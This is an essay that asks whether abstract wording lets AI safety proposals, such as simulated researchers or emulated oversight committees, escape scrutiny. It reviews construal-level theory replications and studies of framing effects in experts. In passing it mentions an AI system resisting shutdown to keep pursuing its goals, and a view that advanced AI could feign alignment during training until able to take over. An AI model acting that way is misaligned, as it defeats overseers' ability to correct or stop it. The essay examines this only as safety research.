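# Abstract Framing and the Uncritical Acceptance of AI Safety Proposals

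## The claim that abstract safety plans escape criticism

An AI safety proposal is a plan for preventing harm that advanced artificial intelligence might cause. Some proposals depend on thinkers who do not exist yet, such as researchers living in a computer simulation, wiser versions of present people, or software copies of human brains. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong suspects that simulation plans in particular receive less criticism than they deserve because people think about them too abstractly.

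In a comment on his LessWrong post *Would I think for ten thousand years?* (11 February 2019), Armstrong suspected that abstract safety plans escape criticism. He expected that if someone proposed locking AI safety researchers in an isolated house without internet for ten years to see what they came up with, "we'd be all over the flaws in this ...", and not only because of the other work the researchers could have done in that time. If the plan used a simulation instead of a house, he wrote, people would "flip into far mode" and accept it more readily.

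The post concerns proposals to hand key decisions to idealized versions of ourselves who have had a very long time to think. Armstrong thought it fairly safe to have ten copies of himself each spend a subjective week on ten theorems and return proofs or counterexamples. Having a copy think about morality for ten thousand years and then decide what to do is riskier, because it could cause value drift, a change in what a person or group cares about that their earlier selves would not have endorsed. When a commenter, Wei Dai, asked what had prompted the worry, Armstrong mentioned one written case and otherwise mainly conversations. People would describe a plan to simulate humans for long periods, he would ask whether they had considered value drift, and often they had not.

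Armstrong also gave reasons to think the simulation would be worse than the house. Most simulation plans remove the variety of approaches and institutional cultures in present-day research, along with the feedback researchers get from colleagues and the outside world. People in a simulation might also know that somebody could adjust their minds, emotions and tiredness, and Armstrong was unsure how he would react to that. He did not think such plans were hopeless, but he wanted a lot of psychologists and some anthropologists to help design them.

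This claim rests on Armstrong's impression from conversations, not on an experiment. Armstrong had heard people propose simulation plans without seeing a major flaw, but the house plan was hypothetical, so its hostile reception is a guess, though a plausible one. Abstraction may not explain the conversations, because someone who has never thought about value drift would probably overlook it in a house too, and criticize the quarrels, boredom and stale information instead. Some of the house's faults might also disappear in a simulation. If ten simulated years took a week of outside time, nobody would have to wait a decade for the answer.

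### Simulation, idealization and emulation plans

A safety proposal normally has a danger, an arrangement meant to remove it, and an argument that the arrangement would work. In Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), the danger is that an AI system will stop people from switching it off, since it could not pursue its goals afterwards. The arrangement is to make shutdown the system's primary goal, and Conitzer asks under what conditions that would be a good idea. This arrangement concerns a machine's goals. The plans that worried Armstrong also involve people, and the success of those plans depends on what the people do or would do.

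Simulation plans rely on people, usually a group of researchers, working on a problem in a virtual environment. The plans are attractive because a fast enough computer could fit years of the group's work into a short stretch of our time. Whether such a plan works depends on the life the group leads inside the simulation.

Idealization plans rely on what improved versions of people would conclude. An AI system might predict those conclusions without anyone actually going through the improvement. The best-known example is coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky for an AI that would act on what humanity would choose if "we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were".

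Emulation plans rely on software copies of brains to do safety research or supervise AI systems. The planner trusts the copies because they are supposed to think as the originals do. A simulated researcher may well be an emulation, so one plan can belong to two kinds and have the weaknesses of both.

### Hanson's near and far modes

"Far mode" is the economist Robin Hanson's name for the abstract way people think about distant things, and near mode is the detailed way they think about things close at hand. Hanson took the idea from psychology. His *Near-Far Summary* gives its official name as construal-level theory and credits the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman.

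Construal-level theory (CLT) holds that greater psychological distance makes people think more abstractly, which then changes their judgements. Psychological distance is how far something feels from oneself, here and now, in time, space, social closeness or likelihood. Construal level is how abstractly a person represents something. At a high level people think about purposes and essentials, and at a low level about steps and details. According to Trope and Liberman's *Temporal Construal*, people represent a distant event by a few abstract features that seem to convey its essence, and a near one by more concrete and incidental details. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a friend's wedding. A year before, a guest thinks of well-dressed people and the value of celebrating the couple's love. The day before,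 the guest thinks about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony.

Hanson extended this idea in a November 2008 post, reprinted in Arjun Panickssery's collection *Our Thinking*, that listed things that bring one another to mind. Thoughts of here, now and us bring to mind detail, context and safe, feasible acts, while thoughts of there, then and them bring to mind schematic descriptions, confident predictions and risky acts in the service of grand goals. Real events mostly do not divide this way, so Hanson expected people who think about the distant future to be overconfident, to rely on trends and theories, and to neglect feasibility. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, he gave an everyday example. People readily say they will have a happy marriage, but find it harder to say whether things will work out next week with the person they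 are seeing now, even though a happy marriage would have to consist of such weeks.

Hanson's *Beware Commitment* also applies the idea to a safety plan, treating coherent extrapolated volition as an extreme attempt to bind the future to far-mode ideals. Michael Vassar objected that Yudkowsky knew the danger of giving a machine a fixed list of commandments. Hanson granted that the proposal could be read as free of mistakes by definition, but he answered that anyone implementing it would have to add a lot of consequential detail, and that one could imagine otherwise only in far mode. This argument is very close to Armstrong's complaint, but it concerns an idealization plan rather than a simulation.

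Both complaints go beyond the psychological evidence. Hanson's 2008 post quotes a finding that the further off a guest lecture was, the more its appeal depended on how interesting it was and the less on whether the time was convenient. But people who give less weight to an inconvenient time may still know that it is inconvenient. Scrutiny is how hard reviewers look for flaws in a plan, and measuring it requires counting the valid flaws they find, not only recording whether they approve. A shift in what people care about may reduce scrutiny, but it is not itself a reduction in scrutiny.

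### Four things that "abstract" can mean

Part of the difficulty is that the word "abstract" can refer to at least four properties of a plan. An invented plan helps distinguish them. In it, a committee of emulated people must approve any high-stakes decision before a powerful AI system carries it out.

A writer may describe this plan by its purpose rather than its steps, saying that the committee will keep the system's conduct in line with human values. Psychologists treat this as the difference between why and how. *Abstract Mindsets Increase Believability of Spatially Distant Online Messages* gives the example of being environmentally friendly, which means recycling or taking the bike at the low level and making the world a better place at the high level. The statement about human values leaves out the mechanism, so nothing in it prompts a reader to ask whether the system has to wait for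 a verdict, or who stops it if it goes ahead anyway.

A writer may also list a plan's steps but omit details such as quantities. Suppose the system makes 10,000 high-stakes decisions a day and five members spend an hour on each. That requires 50,000 person-hours a day, or 6,250 members working eight-hour days. Faster emulations would shorten the queue but use more computing power, and someone would have to work out how much. Real proposals leave out at least as much. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, Hanson (2021) quotes advocates of a long pause in which humanity would work out what is valuable before doing anything ambitious and irreversible. The lengths they give for the pause range from centuries to millions of years.

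A plan can also specify every step and number and still be distant or hypothetical. The committee plan might fill two hundred pages but take effect only once brain emulation works, which its designers expect around 2060. A reader may overlook that the dangerous system could arrive decades before the committee meant to supervise it.

The remaining sense is assuming ideal conditions, which the philosopher Onora O'Neill would not call abstraction. In *Justice, Gender and International Boundaries* (1989), abstracting means leaving a feature out, so that nothing in the argument depends on it, while idealizing means relying on a feature that the real things may lack. Where they lack it, the argument does not apply. Her example is John Rawls, whose theory of justice asks what principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. This is abstraction, because it leaves something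 out. But Rawls also suggests thinking of the choosers as heads of families, which assumes that one member can justly speak for the others. O'Neill argues that this assumption hides the question of justice between men and women. In the committee plan, "emulated people" leaves out the members' ages and professions, which may be harmless, but "impartial and well-informed people" is an idealization. If the actual members split into factions, or learn about each decision only from the AI system they are judging, the argument for the plan fails, no matter how much detail is added.

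Armstrong's plan to "lock researchers in a house for ten years" is no more detailed than his plan to "simulate researchers for ten years". Each is a single line that doesn't mention food, quarrels or who may leave. But the house is nearer and more familiar, so readers can supply the missing details from what they know about houses and confinement. The simulation is hypothetical, which tempts them to assume that its operators will arrange everything well. If familiarity explains most of the difference in how readers respond, then reviewers lack knowledge rather than the right frame of mind, and somebody who has spent a winter at a polar station might help a panel as much as rewriting the plans would.

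### The claim in testable parts

Armstrong's remark bundles together four claims, any of which could be false while others are true.

One assumption behind this claim is that distance makes thought abstract. This is the core idea of construal level theory (CLT), but Calderon and colleagues found only limited support for it among 11,775 participants.

Another claim is that abstract thought, or abstract wording, lowers scrutiny. If wording does this, it would be a framing effect, a change in judgement caused by describing the same thing differently. An experimenter could test this by giving two groups of reviewers the same plan, worded abstractly for one group and concretely for the other, and counting the valid flaws each group finds. This claim could be true even if the one about distance is false, because authors can describe even a plan for next week abstractly, and the wording alone could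 make readers careless.

Armstrong's remark also implies that experts are affected, since he was talking about people who devise safety plans. Psychologists, however, very often study students, and the median age in Calderon and colleagues' sample was 20. Specialists might resist the effect because they know where such plans usually fail. They might also be more susceptible to it if they have grown used to words like "simulation" and stopped asking what those words mean.

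The proposed remedy is concretization, which means rewriting a plan in terms of particular people, places, machines, durations and quantities to find its flaws. Even if abstract wording lowers scrutiny, concrete wording may not restore it, because detail can also persuade. In *Near-mode thinking on AI* (2024), the safety researcher Olli Järviniemi describes having long dismissed the idea of automating safety research, until a concrete sketch made it easier to take seriously. In the sketch, a language model is given a stack of good papers, suggests a hundred follow-up ideas and designs experiments, which copies of it run before sending the write-up to a human. Järviniemi expected this version to fail for dozens of reasons but still became more receptive to the general idea. Approval rose even though many flaws were visible, so measuring approval alone would give a misleading picture of the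 sketch's effect.

The same post gives an example in which the abstract claim was about danger rather than safety. Järviniemi had been confident that advanced AI would by default play along with its training until it could take over. Thinking through the specific abilities this deception requires made that confidence seem excessive. Vague descriptions may therefore protect claims about danger from criticism as well as safety plans, and a reviewer who makes only the plans concrete will bias the comparison between them.

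A reviewer judging a plan would do well to weigh the evidence first, because it determines how much effort to spend rewriting the plan and how far to trust a panel's first impression. The next step is to rewrite the plan in concrete terms, if possible as a physical equivalent that ordinary people could carry out with ordinary means and that keeps the features on which the plan depends. Armstrong's house is a rough example. The reviewer then checks the rewritten version against the original, because a house has faults that a simulation lacks, and an objection to the house may not apply to the simulation. If a panel makes the decision, the last step is to test the panel by giving some members the abstract version and others the concrete one, then counting the valid flaws each group reports.

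## What research on psychological distance supports

The usual explanation of Armstrong's observation comes from construal-level theory. In this account, a ten-year simulation is remote and hypothetical, so people picture it abstractly and leave out the quarrels and the stale information. Psychologists have published hundreds of experiments on the theory since the late 1990s. The older experiments support it much better than the recent ones, and a large test published in April 2026 found almost no effect of distance on abstraction.

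### From distance to judgement

Distance in time, space, social closeness or likelihood should make people think more abstractly, which psychologists call the direct effect. Hypothetical events count as distant in likelihood. Downstream effects are the changes in judgement that abstract thinking is then supposed to cause, for example in how well people expect to do at a task or how many hours they agree to volunteer.

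*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary defending the theory against the 2026 test, explains the direct effect by arguing that higher-level constructs change less over distance. Somebody planning a holiday for next summer can't know which train they will catch, but can be fairly sure of wanting a rest, so it makes sense to think about purposes while the details are unsettled. Some of the vagueness in a safety plan may be unavoidable for the same reason, and a critic who demands details that can't yet be known, such as staffing in 2060, will get invented ones.

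To test the direct effect, experimenters need a measure of how abstractly someone is thinking. The most widely used is the Behavior Identification Form (BIF), which the psychologists Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner published in 1989. It lists 25 everyday activities and gives two descriptions of each. The choices for "locking a door" are "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". The score is the number of abstract descriptions a person picks. The form therefore measures little beyond whether people describe an action by how it is done or why. Someone who describes a plan step by step but forgets the quantities, or assumes that committee members will be impartial, could still get a low score, which indicates concrete thinking.

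One of the two findings most relevant to safety plans concerns desirability (how good the end result would be) and feasibility (how easy it is to reach). Liberman and Trope (1998), in *The Role of Feasibility and Desirability Considerations in Near and Distant Future Decisions*, had students choose between course assignments that differed in interest and difficulty. Interest counted for more and difficulty for less when the work was weeks away than when it was about to begin. If reviewers of safety plans behave like those students, a plan with an excellent aim but doubtful feasibility will look best to them when its implementation is far off.

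The other finding is closer still to Armstrong's claim because it concerns the objections people think of. In *The Pros and Cons of Temporally Near and Distant Action*, Eyal, Liberman, Trope and Walther (2004) asked people for arguments for and against actions such as introducing a new exam procedure or a public policy. The further in the future the action was, the more arguments people produced in favour of it and the fewer against. The proposed explanation is that objections are secondary. A medicine's side effects matter only if it works, but whether it works matters regardless of its side effects. On this account, people who are thinking abstractly keep the primary considerations in mind and lose sight of the objections first.

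This comes close to measuring scrutiny, but it counts arguments of any quality, whereas a reviewer needs to find valid ones. People may also reasonably raise fewer objections to a distant policy because there is more time to fix its flaws. That reason applies to a safety plan held back by a shortage of computing power, which may well disappear in twenty years, but not to one threatened by value drift among simulated researchers, since starting the simulation later would not by itself prevent the drift.

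### Evidence before the large replication

Psychologists usually report these effects as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. In the first BIF study by Liberman and Trope, 32 people imagined doing the activities either tomorrow or next year, and d was 0.92. At that size, a random person from the "next year" group would give more abstract answers than one from the "tomorrow" group about 74% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

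The main summary of the older literature is favourable. In *The effects of psychological distance on abstraction*, Soderberg, Callahan, Kochersberger and colleagues (2015) ran one meta-analysis of direct effects and another of downstream effects, and found a medium-sized average effect in both. The direct effect remained after they corrected for unpublished studies, with a 95% confidence interval that reached down to 0.23. Results varied with the size of the gap between the near and far dates and with the type of measure. They also wrote in the abstract that the effects "replicate across time, researchers, and settings", but that claim has not held up well.

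Small samples explain much of the problem. According to Calderon and colleagues, the median experiment on the direct effect had 70 participants. With two equal groups of 35, a difference is statistically significant only if d is about 0.48 or more. If journals mainly print significant results, the published effects from such experiments will be medium-sized whether the true effect is medium, small or absent.

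Sánchez and colleagues (2021) ran a larger study that again compared near and distant times on the BIF. They preregistered it, fixing the hypothesis and analysis before seeing the data. With 484 people in the data set, they found a positive effect of d = 0.276, less than a third of the 1998 figure. This would still be a real effect of distance on abstraction, but too small for most of the older experiments to have detected reliably.

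Maier and colleagues then reanalysed the data that Soderberg and colleagues collected, in a 2024 preprint that Calderon and colleagues describe. They corrected for missing studies using robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA), which fits many statistical models of how studies might be missing from the literature, weights each model by how well it fits the data, and averages their estimates. The corrected estimate of the direct effect was near zero. They also found many more positive results in the literature than studies of that size should produce, even if the theory were right.

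Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a post on a blog about the credibility of psychological research, argues that RoBMA's default settings pull estimates towards zero in two ways. Models that allow an effect start by giving more weight to small effects, which shrinks the estimate if the data are weak. The method then averages in models that fix the effect at exactly zero, and these start with half of the total weight. The post tests RoBMA on simulated literatures where the true average effect is 0.20, individual effects vary widely, and only positive results are published. Across 100 runs, RoBMA's average estimate was 0.065, and 31% of runs produced moderate evidence that the average effect was exactly zero.

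This objection weakens the inference from "RoBMA gives nearly zero" to "there is no effect". It does not show that the theory is right, and the critic did not intend it to. The blog's earlier post *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022) predicted that the planned multilab replication would find an effect below 0.2, even if the large sample made it statistically significant. The size of the error in this case is also unknown, because the invented literatures were not modelled on construal-level research. Every correction of this kind relies on a guess about unpublished studies, which researchers can avoid by collecting new data with publication promised in advance.

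### The 78-lab replication

Calderon and colleagues did this as a registered report, in which a journal reviews the methods first and agrees to publish the study whatever the results. Their project, the Construal Level International Multilab Replication (CLIMR), collected data from 11,775 people in 78 labs across 27 countries and regions between July 2023 and October 2024.

To choose what to replicate, the team looked for experiments that changed one kind of distance and measured abstraction directly. It tested five measures of abstraction by explicitly asking people to imagine events abstractly or concretely. Only the BIF changed as expected, and the effect was large (d = 1.42). For time and space, the team repeated well-known studies from 1998 and 2006 with slightly modified versions of the original materials. It found no suitable study of social distance or likelihood, so it designed new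 experiments on the same pattern.

Each participant did either the close or the distant version of one experiment. Positive numbers in the table mean more abstract answers in the distant version, as the theory predicts. The last column allows for a flaw in the BIF that the next few paragraphs describe.

| Distance | Close and distant versions | Original d | New d (95% interval) | New d, allowing for the flaw |
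|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Doing the activities tomorrow, or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) | 0.12 |
| Space | Moving to a home just outside one's own city, or a distant one | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) | 0.03 |
| Social | Picturing a similar person doing them, or a dissimilar one | None | −0.27 (−0.35 to −0.19) | 0.006 |
| Likelihood | Helping a friend who has a 95% chance of moving, or 5% | None | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) | 0.03 |

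Only distance in time had an effect in the predicted direction that was distinguishable from zero, and it was tiny. People who imagined next year picked 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19, and people who imagined tomorrow picked 9.09. In the comparison of random pairs, the 74% from 1998 falls to about 52%. Five of the 19 activities showed a clear effect in the predicted direction and five in the opposite direction. An 80% chance of detecting an effect this small would require 4,927 participants, about seventy times the usual sample.

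The results also varied no more from lab to lab than chance would produce, so it is hard to argue that the effect is strong in some places and absent in others. The effect was no larger in labs where participants felt the difference in distance more strongly.

Only the social result reversed the prediction. People described the activities of someone similar to themselves more abstractly than those of a stranger with whom they had little in common. The form itself turned out to explain this, because its abstract options sound nicer. "Securing the house", for example, sounds more admirable than "putting a key in the lock". A peer reviewer had raised this possibility before the study began, and separate groups of raters confirmed it. They rated the abstract options as more positive by d = 0.67 when judging each option alone, and by d = 0.75 when comparing the two.

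Psychologists call this pleasantness valence, and here it was a confound, meaning that it varied along with the difference under study. Participants seem to have chosen kinder descriptions for people like themselves, and the kinder descriptions happened to be the abstract ones. When Calderon and colleagues estimated the effect for equally pleasant options, the social effect was almost zero (d = 0.006). The temporal effect rose slightly, from 0.08 to 0.12, and the other two hardly changed. So the confound explains the one surprising result, but accounting for it did not reveal a large effect of distance.

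CLIMR (2024), a report on the valence problem by the same team, reanalysed the best earlier evidence, a study by Sánchez and colleagues, and found that the temporal effect shrank to 0.03 for equally pleasant options. This correction is shaky. On the report's scale, the uncorrected effect is about 0.14, which falls within the interval around the corrected figure (−0.10 to 0.17). The drop also appears only if the model lets valence change the strength of the distance effect, and in the replication's own data valence changed it in the opposite direction. Sánchez and colleagues may therefore have found a small true effect.

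The same report contains an exception that matters for simulation plans, because those plans are hypothetical. In a study of 100 people by Grinfeld and colleagues, making events hypothetical raised the odds of choosing the abstract description more than fivefold, and the effect held after the correction for valence. This literature gives plenty of reasons to distrust such large effects in small samples. The replication's likelihood experiment doesn't settle whether hypothetical events make people think more abstractly, because it varied only how likely the friend's move was in an imaginary story and didn't compare an imaginary event with a real one.

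SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a talk at the Budapest meeting of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, reported a broader check that replicated 20 randomly selected published studies, with samples 2.5 times the original size and 6,513 people in total. Nineteen of the 20 replications failed. The average effect was a correlation below 0.10, which corresponds to a d of about 0.2 at most. Random selection matters because defenders of the theory can always blame the choice of measure and studies when a replication covers only one measure and two famous studies.

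### Objections from the theory's defenders

According to the commentary *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, many of the participants were inattentive, some were not native speakers of the language they read, and some translations lost the original meaning. It describes the manipulations of distance as confusing, weak or confounded with valence. It reports a reanalysis of part of the data and a new replication, both of which show an effect of time on abstraction.

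Calderon and colleagues had already run analyses that address some of these concerns. About 17% of participants, a large share, failed a question about the only thing that differed between the groups, such as whether they had been asked to imagine activities happening tomorrow or next year. When the researchers removed these participants, the temporal effect stayed at 0.08, but its interval now just included zero. They also found no sign that effects differed by country or language, as would be expected if poor translations were to blame. Neither check is complete. Someone can answer one multiple-choice question correctly without paying attention to the rest, and comparing languages reveals little about foreign students who took the English version.

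The evidence is mixed on whether the manipulations were too weak. People rated the distant versions as much more distant than the close ones, with d between 0.98 and 1.98. But they were rating a manipulation from an experiment they had not taken part in, after reading an explanation of what distance meant. The team did this so that ratings would not depend on memory or earlier answers. The commentary fairly objects that this did not check the actual manipulations, since people can know that next year is further off than tomorrow without feeling it while they think about painting a room. For time and space, however, the manipulations came from the original studies. If telling people "next year" is too weak to change how they think, it is hard to see how it produced an effect of 0.92 in 1998.

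The new replication deserves more weight than the complaints because it adds data. The 78-lab result was slightly positive, so it is compatible with a temporal effect. The dispute is over how large the effect is and whether a better instrument would show a larger one. Calderon and colleagues themselves cite a 2023 study by Nguyen and colleagues which suggests that a modified BIF may give larger and more reliable temporal effects. A second commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, also raises doubts about design and measurement, but argues against declaring the theory a success or a failure. It recommends that researchers instead record evidence in a form that lets them revise the theory as results come in.

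CLIMR has made such revision easier by publishing its data and code, so critics can apply their own exclusions and see what changes. Its repository also includes further analyses of data quality, language, and each item on the form. For now, the most favourable reasonable reading is that distance in time makes people think slightly more abstractly, with an effect size of perhaps 0.1 to 0.3, and that the evidence for other kinds of distance is weaker. Even if that reading is correct, it would not explain why a panel criticises the house proposal harshly but accepts the simulation proposal with little scrutiny.

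### What remains of the explanation for safety plans

The medium-sized downstream effects of distance in the older literature are too large to have come about through abstraction, unless the BIF fails to measure most of what abstraction is. Suppose distance raises abstraction by 0.08 of a standard deviation and, very generously, that each standard deviation of abstraction shifts a judgement by a whole standard deviation. Distance would then shift the judgement by 0.08 of a standard deviation through abstraction. Even the figure from Sánchez and colleagues would give a shift of less than 0.3. Calderon and colleagues raise the same problem and ask researchers to look for explanations that don't rely on the theory.

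The downstream findings may also be inflated, since they come from the same era and often from similar samples. But the large replication did not test them. In the replication atlas kept by FORRT, an open-science group, the page on *The role of feasibility and desirability considerations in near and distant future* records one failed replication of the 1998 article, by Calderon and colleagues. They repeated only the BIF experiment and deliberately left out ratings of feasibility and desirability, which they did not regard as a direct measure of abstraction. They did not test the finding about arguments for and against either. Both findings could be true for reasons unrelated to abstraction, such as the extra time a distant plan leaves to fix problems.

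Moral judgement is one area where independent researchers have retested a downstream effect of psychological distance, with mixed results. The researchers who proposed the theory reported in 2008 that people judge wrongdoing more harshly when it is distant. Žeželj and Jokić (2014), in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, ran four high-powered replications and found no systematic effect of temporal distance, though the effect of social distance replicated. One of the four varied how people thought instead of varying distance. In that experiment, people prompted to think concretely about how something is done condemned transgressions more harshly than people prompted to think about why it is done.

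This result contradicts the original prediction that abstract thinkers would judge more severely. It fits Armstrong's suspicion fairly well, since the abstract thinkers were more lenient. *Thinking of Why a Transgression Occurred May Draw Attention to Extenuating Circumstances*, by Eyal, Liberman and Trope, suggests that asking why somebody did wrong brings excuses to mind. That explanation would not carry over to safety plans, because asking why a committee of emulated people should approve an AI system's decisions brings to mind the danger the committee is meant to prevent. Thinking about that danger might make a reader more forgiving of the committee, or it might lead the reader to ask whether the committee could prevent anything.

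Armstrong's observation may therefore still be true, but it no longer has its usual explanation. Calderon and colleagues varied psychological distance and measured which wording people preferred. They did not measure how many flaws people found in a plan, so abstract wording could still make readers less critical. The predictions in experiments on business pitches come from construal-level theory, but the findings about wording do not depend on the theory being right.

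The valence ratings suggest that abstract wording could help a weak plan by making it more appealing. Raters liked "why" descriptions of ordinary chores better than "how" descriptions, even though neither was written to persuade them. A safety plan stated as a purpose, such as keeping an AI system's conduct in line with human values, may get the same benefit. This is an inference from household activities to a very different kind of text, and people who like a description may still notice its flaws. But the ratings do suggest that anyone comparing an abstract plan with a concrete one should check that the two sound equally attractive. Otherwise the comparison will mix the effect of abstractness with the effect of appeal, as the BIF does.

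Asking people directly to think abstractly or concretely moved the BIF by 1.42, while changing "tomorrow" to "next year" moved it by 0.08. Part of the larger effect is surely obedience, because people told to think concretely will tend to pick the concrete answer. Still, a reviewer who wants a panel to consider the details of a simulation should ask about them directly, including the number of researchers, the rooms, the hours, and who can stop the program. Telling the panel to imagine that the simulation starts next week will probably do very little.

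## Whether expertise protects against framing effects

Making an event seem further away has little effect on people's thinking, but changing the wording of a problem can have a large one. Specialists mostly don't resist this effect, even though they know the subject and can fill in what a description leaves out. Doctors, accountants, philosophers and judges have all given different answers to differently worded versions of the same problem, and the wording often affected them about as much as it affected people without their training.

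None of these experiments used AI safety plans. The most famous ones compare gains with losses, which tests framing cleanly but has little to do with abstraction. Experiments on legal principles and on lists of possible failures come closer to Armstrong's claim.

### Gains and losses

*On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (McNeil et al., 1982) asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery offers better odds of surviving five years but carries a risk of immediate death. In the figures that Carleton College uses to teach the problem, 90 of every 100 surgery patients survive the operation and its aftermath, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. With radiation, all 100 survive the treatment, 77 are alive after one year and 22 after five.

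Some respondents read their chances of living and others their chances of dying. All three groups found surgery more attractive when the figures described living. In the retelling on *Puzzle*, a teaching page from Statistics.com, 84% of doctors chose surgery after reading about 90% survival in the first month, and 50% chose it after reading about 10% mortality.

McNeil and colleagues also varied whether respondents knew which treatment was which. Respondents favored surgery more when it was named. This may be reasonable, because doctors know things about surgery that aren't in the survival figures. The word "simulation" may also bring associations to a safety plan, but they can't come from experience, because nobody has yet observed a group of simulated researchers working for ten years.

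The physicians in this experiment imagined themselves as patients, which is different from advising a patient. Siminoff and Fetting's *Effects of outcome framing on treatment decisions in the real world* examined how 100 patients and physicians made actual decisions about further treatment for breast cancer, and found no significant link between the framing of the outcomes and the treatment chosen. This is a weak test, though, because the physicians tended to frame outcomes in similar ways, which left little variation to study.

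Doctors in Geneva were about as biased by framing as patients were when judging how much a treatment helps. Researchers surveyed every doctor there and 1,121 people who had recently been in hospital. According to I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit; doctors just as prone as patients* (2011), respondents saw the most benefit when they read the relative reduction in deaths and the least when they read survival rates. A drug that cuts deaths from 4 in 100 to 3 in 100, for instance, reduces mortality by a quarter but raises survival only from 96% to 97%. People judged most accurately when they had several of these figures together, which suggests that a reviewer should ask for more than one description of a plan.

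Philosophers should be harder to sway with framing, since they spend their careers looking for irrelevant differences between examples. Some have argued on these grounds that philosophers' intuitions deserve more trust than other people's, which Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls the expertise defence. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested this argument in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015) on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

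One of their problems involved a disease that would kill 800 people. Program A would save 200 for certain. Program B had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read about the same programs in terms of how many people would die. The expected number of survivors is 200 in every case, but people who read about deaths were much more willing to choose Program B.

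Accountants respond in much the same way. In *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*, Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025) gave similar problems to 259 certified public accountants, who averaged about 11 years of experience, and to 648 students. The table shows the share of each group that chose the gamble.

| Group | Wording about gains | Wording about losses | Difference |
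|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 32% | 79% | 47 points |
| Other academics | 43% | 83% | 40 points |
| Accountants | 42% | 78% | 36 points |
| Students | 30% | 65% | 35 points |

The two studies used somewhat different problems, so only comparisons within each study are safe. The experts did not show a smaller framing effect in either study. The accountants also had no special advantage on a business problem, where their training should have helped most. They were more confident in their choices than the students.

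Reyna and colleagues explain this with fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people store both the exact figures and the gist of what they read, and decide mainly by the gist. In the first wording, the gist is a choice between some people living for certain and a gamble in which some live or none do, so the certain option looks better. In the second, the choice is between some people dying for certain and a gamble in which some die or none do, so the gamble looks better. On this theory, expertise gives no protection, because experts also rely on gist, however good they are at arithmetic. Results from a short cognitive reflection test, made up of three puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, fit this account. Responses to the two wordings differed by 19 points among students who solved none of the puzzles and by 44 points among those who solved all three.

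If that explanation is right, a specialist who reads "simulate the best researchers for ten years" may take away something like "clever people get more time to think" and judge the plan on that. No experiment has tested this, and a reader of a safety plan has to condense far more than two numbers.

Psychologists disagree about whether such choices are irrational. "200 people will be saved" might mean that at least 200 will be saved, in which case the two wordings describe different prospects. Reyna and colleagues told participants that every number was exact, and the effect remained. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, nevertheless argues that framing effects show how well human judgement adapts to its surroundings, not just how irrational it is. Most people choose their words for a reason, so a listener can often learn something from the choice.

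### Reflection and the order of cases

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested whether deliberation reduces framing effects. They told half their participants to consider arguments on both sides and how they might respond to other ways of describing the case, then made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent about twice as long on the moral dilemmas as the others, but their framing effects were no smaller. Philosophers who claimed expertise on framing effects did not do detectably better either, although that group was small.

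The same experiment varied the order of some cases. In one, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, which many people judge to be worse, the only way to save the five is to push a hiker into its path. When the diversion came first, 24% of respondents gave the two acts the same moral rating, but when the push came first, 45% did. People who had just condemned the push seem to have judged the diversion more severely to stay consistent. Among professors specializing in ethics, the share who gave equal ratings rose from 26% to 56% when the diversion came second. The ethicists' figures include a variant in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor, and only 99 specialists took part, so the result doesn't establish that ethicists are more affected by order than other philosophers.

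In an earlier study, from 2012, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of cases could also change which principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. Support for the doctrine of double effect, which treats harm used as a means as worse than harm that is a side effect, was 62% after one order and 46% after the other. In the larger 2015 study, the figures were 59% and 62%, a small difference in the opposite direction. The evidence that order changes judgements of cases is therefore much better than the evidence that it changes philosophers' principles.

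Reading order matters because a reviewer can easily read Armstrong's house plan just before the simulation plan whose flaws it is meant to expose. Someone who has just criticized the house plan may criticize the simulation plan to be consistent, without having found anything wrong with it.

### Broader comparisons of experts with other people

The political scientist Joshua Kertzer (2022) combined 162 results from experiments on both political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers, and ordinary citizens. After correcting for the number of comparisons, he found that the two groups responded differently in only 19 cases, or about 12%. The experiments covered many kinds of political decision, not only framing.

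Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, found a problem with this seemingly strong evidence that elites are no different. Very few of the treatments had a significant effect on anybody, with 28 affecting ordinary citizens and 30 affecting elites. Two groups that both ignore a treatment will look alike, whatever their abilities. Among the 28 treatments that affected citizens, elites responded differently to 12. That figure probably exaggerates the gap, because selecting treatments that strongly affected citizens also selects cases where the effect on citizens was large by chance. It also doesn't show which group the treatments affected more.

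The evidence on gain and loss framing points more consistently to similar effects in experts and non-experts. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 1998 meta-analysis by Kühberger that found no significant difference between types of participant, and a 2014 experiment in which intelligence analysts showed larger framing effects than students. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making* (2022), a review covering management, finance, medicine and law, finds support for gain and loss framing effects in management but describes the evidence for medical decisions as mixed.

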